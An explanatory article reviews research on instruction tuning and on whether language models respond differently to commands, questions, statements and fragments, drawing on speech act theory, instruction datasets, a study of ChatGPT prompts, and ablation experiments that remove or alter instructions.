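# Instruction tuning and the sensitivity of language models to directive wording in prompts

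## Commands, questions and statements in prompts

Instruction tuning is a stage in training a language model, an AI system that generates text by predicting one small piece at a time. It turns a model that mostly continues the text it receives into one that mostly follows the instructions in it. Users word their prompts, the text they give the model, very differently. One might write "Classify this review", while another writes "Can you tell me if this review is positive?" People often claim that explicit commands make a model stick more closely to the task, and that instruction tuning makes models more sensitive to the language of commands. The evidence on both claims is mixed, and the second can mean two different things.

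### Why a base model may continue a request

A base model is a language model that has had only the first stage of training. Its developers train it on a very large body of text, mostly web pages but also textbooks, academic papers and code, to give a high probability to each next token (a word or part of a word). It learns to predict the requests in this material in the same way as any other text.

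The standard illustration comes from Jan Leike, who headed alignment research at OpenAI when the company was trying to make GPT-3 do what users wanted. Kahn (2022) reported in *OpenAI says its making progress on “The Alignment Problem”* that a user who typed "Please explain the moon landing to a six-year old" might get back "Please explain climate change to a six-year old", followed by similar lines. In Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), Leike attributed this to GPT-3 "trying to guess a pattern if this was text on a random webpage". That seems right, because a line like the one about the moon landing could easily appear in a list of essay topics, where the next line would most likely be another topic.

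Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025), in *Position*, a paper on the pitfalls of testing base models for reasoning, describe how a base model can continue a multiple-choice question with "C" and then explain why C is incorrect. This reproduces a pattern found in textbooks, which sometimes print a question, then a wrong answer, then an explanation of the mistake. Someone who reads only the "C" will record an error, even though the model has continued the text well. The same ambiguity affects experiments on wording, because changing "Classify this review" to "Is this review positive?" also changes the kind of text the prompt resembles.

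In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) measured how far base models fall short as assistants. They tuned Llama-2-7B and OLMo-7B on 1,030 examples and had an AI judge compare each tuned model's replies with its base version's. The judge preferred the base version 2.4% of the time for Llama and 4.7% for OLMo, where 50% would mean equal quality.

A recent base model may well carry out a request that GPT-3 would have continued, because it may already have seen instruction data. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025) reports that more and more mainstream models receive some of this data in a middle phase, before instruction tuning proper, and *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) also lists instruction-formatted text among the usual ingredients of that phase. Comparing models before and after instruction tuning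 therefore no longer isolates the effect of the tuning as cleanly. Hewitt and colleagues chose OLMo because its developers had not deliberately put instruction data into its first stage of training.

### What instruction tuning trains

Instruction tuning continues the training of a base model on pairs of an instruction and a good response. Developers join each pair into a single text, with special markers to show where the user's part ends and the reply begins. The model still learns by predicting the next token. What changes is which predictions count. As Chan and colleagues describe, only the tokens of the response contribute to the loss, the number that training pushes down. For a response with tokens r₁, r₂ and so on, the usual loss is the negative log-probability of the response given the instruction:

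loss = −log p(response | instruction) = −[log p(r₁ | instruction) + log p(r₂ | instruction, r₁) + …]

Suppose the instruction is "Classify this review as positive or negative: I walked out after an hour." The target response has two tokens, "Negative" and a marker that ends the text. If the model assigns a probability of 0.5 to "Negative" and then 0.8 to the end marker, the whole response has probability 0.4 and the loss is about 0.92 (using natural logarithms). If further training raises the two probabilities to 0.9 and 0.95, the loss falls to about 0.16. Training on the end marker matters because the model learns to stop after its answer instead of writing the next request in the list.

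The model conditions its response on the words "Classify this review", but they add nothing to this loss, however improbable they are. The formula also has no term that compares two phrasings of one task. If the training data contain "Classify this review" but never "Can you classify this review?", the model has to generalise to reply well to the second. Shi (2025), in *Optimising Language Models for Downstream Tasks*, warns that tuned models may stay sensitive to the exact phrasing of instructions. Masking the instruction is a convention, and Shi also tested counting the loss on the instruction, which helped most where long instructions went with short responses or where training examples were few.

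Most released chat models have also had preference training, in which each example pairs a prompt with a response that people (or another model) preferred and one that they rejected. Instruction tuning gives the model a single good response to imitate, while preference training makes the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one, either directly or through a second model that has learned to score responses. Because most chat models have had both, it is harder to tell how much of their behavior comes from instruction tuning. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, tuned GPT-3 in both ways to make InstructGPT, and their human raters preferred its outputs to GPT-3's 85% of the time at the largest size. Ratings improved when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples, improved further with instruction tuning, and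 improved again with preference training.

### Requests and the sentences that carry them

Philosophers distinguished a request from its grammatical form long before language models existed. Speech act theory, which J. L. Austin founded with *How to Do Things with Words* (1962), studies what people do by speaking, such as promising, warning, asking and ordering. Austin used the word "force" for how a speaker means an utterance, as distinct from its literal meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* gives the example "You'll be more punctual in the future", which can be a prediction, a command or a threat.

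In *A Taxonomy of Illocutionary Acts*, John Searle sorted speech acts into five classes. One of these, the directive, is an attempt by the speaker to get the hearer to do something, whether by mildly suggesting it or by insisting on it. Searle counted questions as directives because the speaker is trying to get the hearer to answer, which is itself a speech act. By this definition, almost every prompt is a directive, whatever its grammatical form.

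Linguists call the grammatical form of a sentence its mood, which can be imperative (a command), interrogative (a question) or indicative (a statement). Mood is often an unreliable clue to force. "Can you pass the salt?" has the form of a question but normally serves as a request. "You're standing on my foot" is a statement that most people would take as a demand to move. The words "shut the door" look like a command, but someone who overhears them may have caught the end of "I intend to shut the door". Listeners settle such cases from context and tone of voice, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. A written prompt has no tone of voice, but the markers around the user's text probably provide some of the context for an instruction-tuned model, because in the training data a successful response always follows them.

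Šekrst and Karlić (2026), in *How to Do Things with Prompts*, apply this theory to requests made to chatbots, with the translation of a song as their example. The classification of a film review allows a similar range:

| Form | Wording | Mood |
|---|---|---|
| Imperative | Classify this review as positive or negative. | Command |
| Infinitival directive | Your task is to classify this review as positive or negative. | Statement |
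| Question | Is this review positive or negative? | Question |
| Indirect request | Can you classify this review as positive or negative? | Question |
| Statement | I need to know whether this review is positive or negative. | Statement |
| Fragment | Review sentiment, positive or negative: | None |

The infinitival directive, which names the action with an infinitive ("to classify"), is hard to classify. By mood it belongs with "I need to know", but it names the requested action as openly as an imperative does. Šekrst and Karlić group a close relative, "I ask you to translate the song", with imperatives as a direct request. Searle's analysis of "I order you to leave" supports this grouping. In his account, the sentence's underlying structure combines "I order you" with "you will leave", so the infinitive stands for the future act that the speaker wants. A study that groups prompts by mood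 will therefore classify the same sentence differently from one that groups them by directness. Fragments are also hard to classify. Šekrst and Karlić list "Translate the song." as an imperative and "translate song" as an incomplete construction, though the two differ only in a capital letter, an article and a full stop.

The table also shows how hard it is to vary mood alone. The plain question and the statement both omit the verb "classify", and the sentences differ in length. If a model did better with the imperative than with the question, the cause could be the command form or the word "classify", which might steer the model towards a one-word label. Comparing the imperative with the "Can you" version is cleaner because they share every word after the opening.

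In English the bare infinitive looks the same as the imperative, so an infinitival directive needs a frame such as "Your task is to". Many other languages use the infinitive by itself as a command. *Prescriptive infinitives in the modern North Germanic languages* (Johannessen, 2016) describes this use in German public notices and in French recipes and instructions. In Polish it can sound rude, whereas Scandinavian parents use it warmly with small children. A French prompt can begin with "Classer cette critique" (infinitive) or "Classez cette critique" (imperative), which are pronounced the same. Findings about English imperatives may not apply to languages where writers can choose between the two forms and the choice affects the social tone.

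### Two meanings of "more sensitive to directives"

A prompt to classify the earlier review, "I walked out after an hour", should produce "Negative", and a prompt to translate it into French should produce a French sentence. The output changes because the requested task has changed, and users want this responsiveness to instructions. They usually do not want wording sensitivity, where the output changes because the same task is phrased differently. An example would be a model that answers "Negative" to "Classify this review as positive or negative" but "Positive" to "Can you classify this review as positive or negative?"

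"Instruction tuning makes models more sensitive to directives" can mean that tuned models are better at doing what a directive asks, or that their output depends more on how the directive is worded. A good assistant needs a lot of the first property and little of the second, but a model can lack both. For example, a model that output "Negative" whatever the prompt would have no wording sensitivity, and it would be useless. A low wording-sensitivity score is therefore of little use until one knows that the model does the task.

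Responsiveness and wording sensitivity also call for different experiments. To test responsiveness, a researcher holds the review fixed, changes the task or removes the instruction altogether, and checks whether the output follows. To test wording sensitivity, the researcher holds both the review and the task fixed, rephrases the request, and measures how often the answer changes. The researcher must first judge that the phrasings state the same task. The natural reply to "Is this review positive or negative?" is a sentence, while the natural reply to "Classify this review" is a label. If a model answers "It's negative" to one and "Negative" to the other, the text differs but the classification is the same, so the researcher has to specify in advance whether a difference in text alone counts as a changed answer.

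Different measures of responsiveness can lead to opposite conclusions about the effect of instruction tuning. Hewitt and colleagues tested whether a model gave an instruction's own response a higher probability than the response to an unrelated instruction. Base Llama-2-7B did so 80.4% of the time and its instruction-tuned version 77.4%. For OLMo, the figures were 74.5% and 74.3%. The test is rough because it compares total probabilities, so a short wrong response can beat a long right one. Still, it found no gain from tuning in either model, although their base versions almost never won when compared on the quality of their replies. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that a base model can rank the right response above a wrong one but rarely write it, because the model gives an even higher probability to text that is not a response at all, such as another request.

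This also makes base models hard to assess in the second experiment. One phrasing might lead a base model to label the review, while another leads it to write a second review. That failure is very different from a tuned model switching from "Negative" to "Positive". A researcher can count the second review as a wrong answer, or ignore the generated text and compare only the probabilities of the two labels. The choice may determine whether instruction tuning appears to have made the model more or less sensitive to wording.

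## How instructions are worded in training data and by users

The loss in instruction tuning has no term for alternative phrasings, so how well a model handles an unusually worded request depends partly on the phrasings in its training data. These phrasings vary widely across the best-known datasets. Researchers wrote some of the instructions for paid human workers and some for models, and customers and language models wrote others.

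### Instructions first written for people

*Cross-Task Generalization via Natural Language Crowdsourcing Instructions* (Mishra, Khashabi and colleagues, 2021) introduced Natural Instructions, an early dataset of this kind. Mishra and colleagues collected directions that other researchers had written for crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online. The directions came from existing datasets, mostly about question answering, and were divided into 61 tasks with 193,000 instances, each an input with its correct output.

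Each task has a long definition that explains it and a "prompt", which is meant to be a one-sentence command. In one task, the definition begins "In this task, we ask you to write a question", and the prompt is "Ask a question on 'event duration' based on the provided sentence." A model trained on the full instruction is therefore given the same request twice, as an infinitival directive ("to write") and as an imperative ("Ask"). At least one prompt is a question instead of a command: "What is the type of the answer corresponding to the given question?"

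Directions for crowdworkers contain a lot that a model does not need. One set included a warning that an AI in the background would also try to answer the workers' questions. The raw directions averaged about 2,500 tokens, and the edited versions about 950. GPT-3 scored higher with the edited version in all four comparisons. For example, on the first task from the Quoref dataset, its score rose from 12.5 to 25.8 on ROUGE-L, which measures an output's overlap with a reference answer on a scale from 0 to 100. Since the editing changed the length, layout and content together, it is unclear which change helped.

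*Super-NaturalInstructions* (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) expanded the approach to 1,616 tasks in 55 languages. Its 88 contributors were language-processing practitioners and students, who reused the directions originally written for crowdworkers where they could. One or two other contributors reviewed each task to check that an average speaker could do it from the instruction. The definition for a task about matching actions with tools includes "Your task is to replace the question mark (?) with the appropriate tool".

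This infinitival form is probably common in the dataset, but it does not seem to dominate. Wang and colleagues print twelve definitions in full, one for each category of test task. Six first give the action as an imperative, as in "Given a document, generate a short title of the document." Two use "Your task is to" or "Your job is to", three use "You must", "You should" or "You need to", and one uses "we ask you". Some definitions switch form partway through. For example, one uses "You must judge" for deciding whether a sentence is a cause or an effect, then continues with "Label the instances". Twelve definitions are far too few to estimate how common each form is across all 1,616 tasks, and the boundaries between forms are debatable, since "You need to generate" also names its action with an infinitive.

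### Turning labelled examples into prompts

Researchers already had many datasets of labelled examples without instructions. A template turns these into instruction data by surrounding each example with fixed text. For the model FLAN, Wei, Bosma and colleagues wrote ten templates for each of 62 datasets (*Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, 2021). Up to three templates per dataset reversed the task, so a dataset for judging film reviews also produced requests to write a review. For classification tasks, the researchers added a list of the allowed answers.

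PromptSource is a tool for writing prompt templates and a shared collection of them. Its guidelines required natural language that a non-specialist adult could understand and encouraged contributors to write five to ten differently phrased prompts per dataset (Nayak, Sharma and colleagues, 2022, *PromptSource*). In *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, Webson, Raffel and colleagues (2021) used part of the collection to train a model called T0. The full collection then held 2,073 prompts for 177 datasets, written by 36 contributors from 24 institutions.

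One of their templates is for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the hypothesis) follows from another (the premise). Suppose a record in the dataset has these three fields:

- Premise: The shop closed at noon on Monday
- Hypothesis: The shop was open on Monday afternoon
- Label: 2

The record becomes a training example in four steps:

1. The template's author writes the input text with two slots: "If PREMISE is true, is it also true that HYPOTHESIS?"
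2. The author lists an answer word for each label. Label 0 (the hypothesis follows) becomes "yes", label 1 (undecided) becomes "maybe", and label 2 (the sentences conflict) becomes "no".
3. A program copies the two sentences into the slots, which gives "If The shop closed at noon on Monday is true, is it also true that The shop was open on Monday afternoon?"
4. The program looks up label 2 and sets "no" as the target response.

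The question is clumsy because the program copies the sentences unchanged, including their capital letters. During training, the model learns to predict "no" after this question. The same record can also be used with other templates. One offers "always", "sometimes" and "never" as options for when the hypothesis is true, and its target for label 2 is "Never". Rephrasing the request also changes the correct answer word, so training on both versions encourages the model to use the options in the prompt.

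Contributors used a wide range of sentence forms. Four templates for TriviaQA, a dataset of trivia questions, express the same request differently. One begins with the infinitival directive "The goal is to predict an English answer string", another uses the imperative "Answer the following question", a third begins "I've always wondered", and a fourth just puts the labels "Question" and "Answer" around the text.

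For many other datasets, though, the sentence form depends on the kind of task. The collection has seven templates for MRPC, a dataset of sentence pairs that may or may not mean the same thing. Five are for judging a pair, and all five use a question, such as "Do the following two sentences mean the same thing?" The other two are for writing a new sentence, and both are imperatives. All fifteen templates for ANLI, a natural language inference dataset, end in a question, although some open with words like "Suppose" or "Assume". A model trained on this material could learn to answer questions with a short label and commands with longer text. If it later answered questions more briefly than commands, this pairing of sentence form with task would be one possible cause.

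FLAN's wording also affects how one should interpret its results. Wei and colleagues show one inference example written in three styles. The style used for T5, an earlier model, is little more than the dataset's name and two labelled fields. The GPT-3 style imitates a page of text, ending with "true, false, or neither? answer:". FLAN's version is a question one might ask a person, "Does the premise entail the hypothesis?" The base model behind FLAN could not follow prompts like that. Given the sentence "The dog runs" and a request to translate it into French, it wrote "The dog runs after the cat". Wei and colleagues therefore tested the base model with GPT-3-style prompts. This is fair to the base model, but it means the comparison with FLAN changes both the training and the wording.

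### Prompts from customers and from models

InstructGPT's training data came closer to real use. Ouyang and colleagues took most of their prompts from customers, who had typed them into a web interface for earlier versions of the model, and hired labelers wrote others. The labelers also wrote responses to about 13,000 prompts for instruction tuning. The researchers used another 33,000 prompts to train a model that scores responses, and 31,000, all from customers, for the final stage of preference training. To illustrate customers' prompts, they wrote examples such as "List five ideas for how to regain enthusiasm for my career." OpenAI has not released the dataset, so outsiders cannot count how often each sentence form appears in it.

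Self-Instruct (2022) replaced most of the human writing with text from a model. It started with 175 tasks written by people, showed GPT-3 a few at a time, and had it write new ones. After filtering, the dataset had about 52,000 instructions. In 2023 a Stanford team used a similar method with a newer OpenAI model to produce Alpaca, a dataset of about the same size. A typical Alpaca instruction is "Give three tips for staying healthy."

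The Stanford team also placed each instruction under a fixed introduction that ends "Write a response that appropriately completes the request." Even an Alpaca instruction phrased as a question therefore follows an imperative. Anyone comparing grammatical moods with a model trained this way has to decide whether to keep the introduction, because removing it would change more than the mood of the instruction.

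### What the published counts cover

The length of instructions is easier to compare across datasets than their grammar. Wang and colleagues give these averages:

| Dataset | Instructions | Who wrote them | Average length in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Instructions | 61 | Researchers, for crowdworkers | 134.4 |
| Super-NaturalInstructions | 1,616 | 88 contributors | 56.6 |
| PromptSource | 2,052 | Volunteers in the research community | 24.8 |
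| FLAN | 620 | The FLAN team | 8.2 |

The figure for Natural Instructions probably covers more than the definitions, which average 65.5 tokens by Mishra and colleagues' count. Adding the separate fields for warnings and things to avoid brings the total to 134.6. Even so, the instructions in the two crowdworker-style datasets are several times as long as FLAN's, so an experiment that compared "Your task is to" definitions with FLAN's questions would mostly compare long, detailed instructions with short ones.

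Self-Instruct used a parser, a program that identifies grammatical structure, to find generated instructions with a main verb and a direct object, as in "write a story". About half had this structure. The rest included questions and more complex commands, such as "Classify whether this tweet contains political content or not", so the count does not separate imperatives from other moods.

In *Did You Read the Instructions?*, Yin, Vig and colleagues (2023) hand-labelled each sentence, or part of a sentence, in the English task definitions of Super-NaturalInstructions by its content. Their eight categories include descriptions of the input, the action to perform, descriptions of the output, and definitions of the labels. On a shared set of 150 definitions, the three annotators' agreement was 0.91 on Fleiss' kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Additional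 details about inputs and outputs made up 44% of the tokens, so the request itself is often a small part of the model's input. The action category does not distinguish "Classify the sentence" from "Your job is to classify the sentence".

PromptSource has a similar gap. Its contributors recorded whether a template kept the dataset's original task and whether it listed the valid answers, but not its grammatical mood. None of these counts covers infinitival directives separately, so the share of "Your task is to" in instruction data is unknown. The text of most of these datasets is public, and a parser could probably find the common versions of the phrase easily.

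### How ChatGPT users phrase requests

Šekrst and Karlić studied how people write to a chatbot. They used ShareChat, an open collection of 142,808 conversations with five chatbots from 2023 to 2025, which users had made public through the chatbots' share buttons. From the English ChatGPT conversations, they sampled 1,000 prompts from 2023 and 1,000 from 2025. Only 462 of the 2023 prompts and 417 of the 2025 prompts opened a conversation; the rest were follow-ups.

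Šekrst and Karlić first annotated 100 prompts by hand to settle their criteria. Claude Opus 4.7 then labelled the whole sample, GPT 5.5 made a second pass, and the researchers checked each label and corrected it where necessary. They did not measure how often independent annotators would agree, which matters for hard distinctions, such as commands versus fragments.

About 98% of the prompts in both years were directives, a category that includes questions. The table shows each form as a share of all directives, with the last four rows recalculated from the published counts:

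| Form | Example | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imperative | Translate the song. | 34.1% | 28.0% |
| Question seeking information | Who wrote this song | 32.3% | 31.4% |
| Statement | I need this song translated. | 17.6% | 19.8% |
| Question requesting a task | Can you translate this song? | 8.5% | 5.2% |
| Fragment | translate song | 4.3% | 9.0% |
| Pasted material with no request | The song's lyrics | 3.9% | 7.6% |

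The columns add up to slightly more than 100% because a few prompts paired a question with a command, such as "Limit your answer to yes or no". Imperatives fell by about 6 percentage points. Treating the prompts as independent random samples gives a margin of error of about 4 points either way, so the fall is unlikely to be due to chance alone, though its size is uncertain. Polite task requests of the "Can you" type also became less common, while fragments and pasted material roughly doubled, so the shift away from commands was mostly towards prompts that gave less explicit instructions.

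A second measure gives a similar result. Among directives that requested a task, the share that named the action, with a verb such as "translate" or "summarize", fell from 62.9% to 48.0%. Part of the decline comes from follow-ups, which can rely on earlier messages. For example, "to English" is a complete request in a conversation about translation. But the share also fell among prompts that opened a conversation, from 67.6% to 55.4%. These prompts are the better comparison with instruction datasets, whose examples usually stand alone.

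Šekrst and Karlić found no prompts of the type "I ask you to translate the song", a form close to the "we ask you" wording in the crowdworker datasets. They had no separate category for "Your task is to" and may have counted such prompts as statements, so their study cannot show how often users write them.

The study has other limits. People may share conversations because they went well or were funny, so private ones could look different. The sample contains only English prompts to one chatbot, and languages with more elaborate systems of politeness could show other patterns. ChatGPT also gained many users between 2023 and 2025, so the change could come from new users who write differently, existing users who changed their habits, or both. Šekrst and Karlić lean towards the view that users have learned how much the system can infer, but their data cannot separate these explanations.

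Šekrst and Karlić also took a preliminary look at prompts from Reddit communities where people discuss prompt writing, and found the opposite trend. Longer prompts with explicit instructions would be closer to the task definitions in Super-NaturalInstructions, so how much users' prompts differ from training data may depend heavily on who is writing.

### What a mismatch could cause

OpenAI does not publish ChatGPT's training data, so outsiders cannot measure how much its training prompts differ from the prompts in this sample. The older public datasets can still show what kinds of problems to expect.

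The most obvious difference is that users often omit the action they want. Nearly every template names an action or asks a question, but in 2025 slightly more than half of the task requests in the sample named no action. Someone who pastes in code might want the model to explain, repair or finish it. A model trained only on complete requests would have little practice at choosing between these actions or asking which one the user meant. This differs from ordinary wording sensitivity because the short prompt contains less information than the full one.

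Models can misread even complete requests, because similar wording has different functions in the training data. In one PromptSource template, the target for "Can we rewrite Sentence 1 to Sentence 2?" is "Yes" or "No". In another, the target for "Could you tell me which one is correct?" is the correct option. A model trained mostly on yes-or-no questions could answer a user's "Can you translate this song?" with "Yes" or "No" instead of a translation.

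Users may also leave out details that template authors included, such as the list of valid answers. Nayak and colleagues report that in early experiments with PromptSource, prompts without this list tended to perform worse than prompts with it. A model asked "What do you make of this review?" could reasonably reply with a paragraph, because the question doesn't list the labels as "Classify this review as positive or negative" does.

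In a small direct test of instruction style, Mishra and colleagues ran two models on the same question-answering tasks, once with wording from Natural Instructions and once with wording from PromptSource. On Quoref, an instruction-tuned version of GPT-3 scored 47 with the first and 43 with the second, while the untuned GPT-3 scored 13 and 2. On DROP, another reading dataset, the tuned model scored 10 and 6 and the untuned model 3 and 2. Both models scored higher on both tasks with the Natural Instructions wording, which was longer. The difference between styles was smaller for the tuned model on Quoref but larger on DROP, so these results do not show which model depended more on the wording. The longer instructions also contained more information about the expected answer, so the test compares whole instructions and does not isolate the effect of grammatical mood.

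A mismatch can affect benchmarks too. Webson and colleagues tested T0 on kinds of task it had not seen in training, but most of the test prompts came from the same PromptSource collection as the training prompts. Good results show that a model can do a new task when someone describes it in a familiar style. They are much weaker evidence that it can handle a three-word fragment from a user, since both the training set and the test set may lack such prompts. Training on many different templates is meant to reduce this problem, but a larger set of full sentences might still leave out fragments and follow-ups.

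People tend to repeat what works, so the growth of fragments could mean that newer models handle them well. But Šekrst and Karlić annotated only the prompts and did not assess ChatGPT's replies, so their figures cannot show whether "translate song" produced a worse translation than the full command.

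## Whether models learn from the instruction text or from the format of the answers

During instruction tuning, a model could learn to work out the task from the instruction, learn what answers look like, or both. For example, it might learn that answers are usually one of the listed labels and stop after a word or two. If it mostly learns what answers look like, the choice between "Classify this review" and "Your task is to classify this review" should hardly matter, because the model would make little use of either.

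Researchers have tested this by removing, shortening or replacing instructions and measuring how much performance drops. Most of these experiments date from 2021 to 2024 and used models far weaker than current ones. Some remove instructions from the training data to test whether a model needs them to learn, while others change the instruction in a trained model's prompt to test whether the model uses it. A model that needs no instructions in training could still depend heavily on the one in its prompt.

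### Tuning with and without instructions

The best-known evidence for the instruction text comes from FLAN. Wei and colleagues wanted to know whether FLAN had gained from its instructions or simply from training on many tasks at once, so they compared three versions of the training data. For translation into French, the inputs looked like this:

| Version | Input |
|---|---|
| No template | The dog runs. |
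| Dataset name | [Translation: WMT'14 to French] The dog runs. |
| Natural instruction (FLAN) | Please translate this sentence to French: 'The dog runs.' |

The target was "Le chien court." each time. Both versions without instructions did substantially worse than FLAN on four groups of tasks left out of the tuning.

The "no template" result is hard to interpret. Wei and colleagues had to test this model with FLAN's instructions because it could not otherwise have identified the task, but its training had included no instructions. It may even have learned in training to guess the task from the look of the input. The "dataset name" version is a fairer comparison because the researchers tested it with instructions and separately with names, and it did worse than FLAN either way. But the name of an unfamiliar dataset conveys little, while an instruction can describe a new task in familiar words.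 The ablation therefore shows that informative text in training helps with new tasks. It does not show that full sentences work better than another format with the same information, and it did not vary grammatical mood.

The "no template" model also lost FLAN's list of allowed answers, which may account for some of FLAN's advantage.

Another result from Wei and colleagues fits the idea that FLAN used its instructions. On seven datasets, the task is so close to finishing a sentence or passage that an instruction adds almost nothing. FLAN beat its base model on only three of these. Instruction tuning improved performance on new tasks for models with 68 and 137 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) but reduced it for models with 8 billion or fewer. Wei and colleagues suggest that learning the training tasks may take up a small model's whole capacity. Most of the evidence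 against models learning from the instruction text comes from models with 11 billion parameters or fewer, so those findings may partly reflect model size.

### Prompts about the wrong task

Webson and Pavlick (2021), in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, tested whether a sensible prompt helps a model in the way that clear directions help a person. Their main task was natural language inference with only two labels, "follows" and "does not follow". They wrote more than 30 templates in five categories, which differ in the text that comes after the premise:

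| Category | Text after the premise |
|---|---|
| Instructive | Are we justified in saying that "HYPOTHESIS"? |
| Moderately misleading | Can that be paraphrased as: "HYPOTHESIS"? |
| Extremely misleading | is this a sports news? HYPOTHESIS |
| Irrelevant | A remark about boiling bonito flakes, then the hypothesis |
| Null | The hypothesis alone |

The researchers trained several models on 4 to 256 examples formatted with each template. They did not train GPT-3, but included 16 examples in its prompt. Every model did as well with irrelevant templates as with instructive ones, regardless of the number of examples. The models generally did far worse with null templates.

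These results are weak evidence about the effect of instructions alone, because a model can work out the task from 16 solved examples. The zero-shot results are more informative. Only the instruction-tuned T0 models scored clearly above chance without examples. The 3-billion-parameter T0 did about as well with misleading templates as with instructive ones. T0++, which has 11 billion parameters and was trained on more datasets, did significantly better with instructive templates than with any other category. This is some evidence that larger models with broader tuning make more use of a prompt's meaning, although the comparison can't separate the effect of size from that of training data.

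Even T0++ did suspiciously well with some bad prompts. It scored 78% with both "Are we justified in saying" and "Is that grammatically correct?" It was clearly not judging grammar in response to the second prompt, because every sentence in the dataset is grammatical, and a model that judged grammar would have always answered "yes" and scored 52.7%.

The model may still have used the prompt. The test compared only the probabilities of "yes" and "no", so the model could not give any other reply. A person given a passage, a second sentence and a choice between yes and no might also guess that the question was whether the sentence follows from the passage. Because the task could be guessed, success with a bad instruction is weak evidence that the model ignores a good one. Webson and Pavlick also point out that models that ignored their prompts altogether should do equally well with every category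 of prompt, but the models they tested did not.

A model can also get the right answer without doing the intended task. *Are Prompt-based Models Clueless?* (2022) reports that RoBERTa, a smaller language model, was trained with prompts on an inference dataset and then scored 98.7% on test items where superficial cues were available and 7.4% on items without them, where random guessing would give 50%. Webson and Pavlick doubt that such shortcuts fully explain their own results, because their models did reasonably well on the same diagnostic test. If shortcuts did play a large part, though, a better description of the task would have helped little.

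The choice of answer words mattered more than the template. For ALBERT, a small model, swapping "yes" and "no" lowered median accuracy by 22.2 percentage points after 32 training examples. T0 learned faster from the question "Does the paragraph start with 'the'?" with the answers "yes" and "no" than from a proper inference question with the answers "cat" and "dog". This is weaker evidence for the answer format than it appears, because no template explained which animal stood for which answer and the models had to learn that from the examples. The experiment shows that unusual answer words are hard to learn, but it doesn't test whether a model would have followed an instruction that defined them.

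### Which parts of a task definition matter

In 2023 two groups ran similar experiments on Super-NaturalInstructions, whose task definitions are much longer. In *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, Kung and Peng (2023) tuned one T5 model with 770 million parameters on full definitions and another on simplified ones. For classification tasks, the simplified version kept only the possible labels, so a paragraph about choosing the sentence that makes a story implausible became "Label: 1. Label: 2." For other tasks, mostly those that require new text, they removed the whole definition. They then tested each model on new tasks, with definitions in the style it was trained on, and the two did almost equally well.

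Kung and Peng also tested random guessing among the allowed labels, which scored 42.6% on the classification tasks. The untuned model scored about 13%, and a model tuned on one instance from each training task scored 43%. That tuning raised the share of replies that were valid labels from 27% to 97%, so nearly all of the early gain could have come from learning to give an allowed answer. With 200 instances per task, however, the score reached 52%, which random guessing cannot explain.

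The simplified definitions still came with two worked examples. Two stories with their correct answers may be enough to reveal the task, which would make the definition partly redundant. Kung and Peng also replaced the answers in the examples with wrong ones and kept the definitions accurate. With up to 50 instances per task, training on these wrong examples barely lowered scores. But wrong examples at test time did lower scores, even for models trained on wrong examples, so the models were using the examples in their prompts.

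The same might be true of definitions. Alpaca, a model tuned on the Alpaca instruction dataset, lost 9.6 points on ROUGE-L for text-generation tasks when it was given one example and no definition. Its classification score fell by only 3.4 points when it was given just the list of labels.

Yin and colleagues used their sentence-by-sentence labels to remove one kind of content at a time. They retrained three models for each change and tested them on 76 tasks that they had set aside, again with two worked examples in every prompt. These are the ROUGE-L scores for the largest model, T5-XL, which has 3 billion parameters:

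| Definition | All tasks | Classification | Generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 53.63 | 70.82 | 41.17 |
| Without descriptions of the input | 51.61 | 64.94 | 41.92 |
| Same words in random order | 48.57 | 64.10 | 37.26 |
| Without information on labels | 43.85 | 55.30 | 35.53 |
| No definition | 44.26 | 55.64 | 35.99 |
| Only task category, reasoning type, domain and labels | 53.21 | 73.43 | 39.24 |

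Information about the labels made up a fifth of the text, yet removing it hurt performance as much as removing the whole definition. In the last row, a few standard fields, with no instructions in sentence form, worked about as well as the full definition.

The model appears to use the instruction text for more than learning which answers are allowed. The label information has two parts, a list of the possible labels and an explanation of what each one means. For tasks whose labels had already appeared in training, removing the list made no difference, while removing the explanations lowered performance by 13.2 points. For tasks with new labels, removing the list lowered performance by 15.9 points and removing the explanations lowered it by 6.1. A familiar label such as "yes" can mean "this sentence is the cause" in one task and "this answer is correct" in another, and the model could use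 the explanation to tell them apart.

The definition also seems to matter more for larger models. Removing it lowered performance by 1.5 points for BART-Large (400 million parameters), 4.0 for T5-Large (770 million) and 9.4 for T5-XL. Three models from two families are too few to establish a trend, but the pattern is consistent with the difference between the smaller T0 model and T0++.

Oddly, removing label information lowered scores in the table by 5.6 points on generation tasks, which have no labels. Yin and colleagues don't explain this. Perhaps a model trained on many definitions that lack the crucial part learns to rely less on definitions in general. If so, retraining experiments, including Kung and Peng's with simplified definitions, underestimate how much an ordinary tuned model uses its instructions.

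Yin and colleagues avoided this problem in another experiment by shortening the definitions only after training. A program deleted from each definition any phrase whose removal did not lower the model's score. T5-XL then did better on new examples with 41% of the text than with all of it (53.1 against 50.3). Only about half of the content describing the action remained, and some definitions lost even the main verb. If a model does the task just as well without the word "generate", it probably does not depend much on whether that verb is an imperative or an infinitive. However, the prompt also contained two worked examples, so the verb mattered less than it would in a typical user request.

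### Training on answers alone

Hewitt and colleagues removed the instruction from each instruction-tuning example, leaving the user's part blank, so the loss became −log p(response | empty text). The model could learn what good responses look like but not which response goes with which instruction. The same AI judge as before then compared the resulting models with normally tuned ones on ordinary requests.

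They also tuned models on instructions and responses from a single narrow task. In the poetry data, for example, every instruction was "Write a poem called" followed by a title. The table shows how often each model won against its normally tuned counterpart:

| Training data | Llama-2-7B | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| Responses only | 43.3% | 43.7% |
| Maths word problems | 23.7% | 30.3% |
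| Poems | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Recipes | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Short Python programs | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| Chess games | 2.1% | 6.3% |

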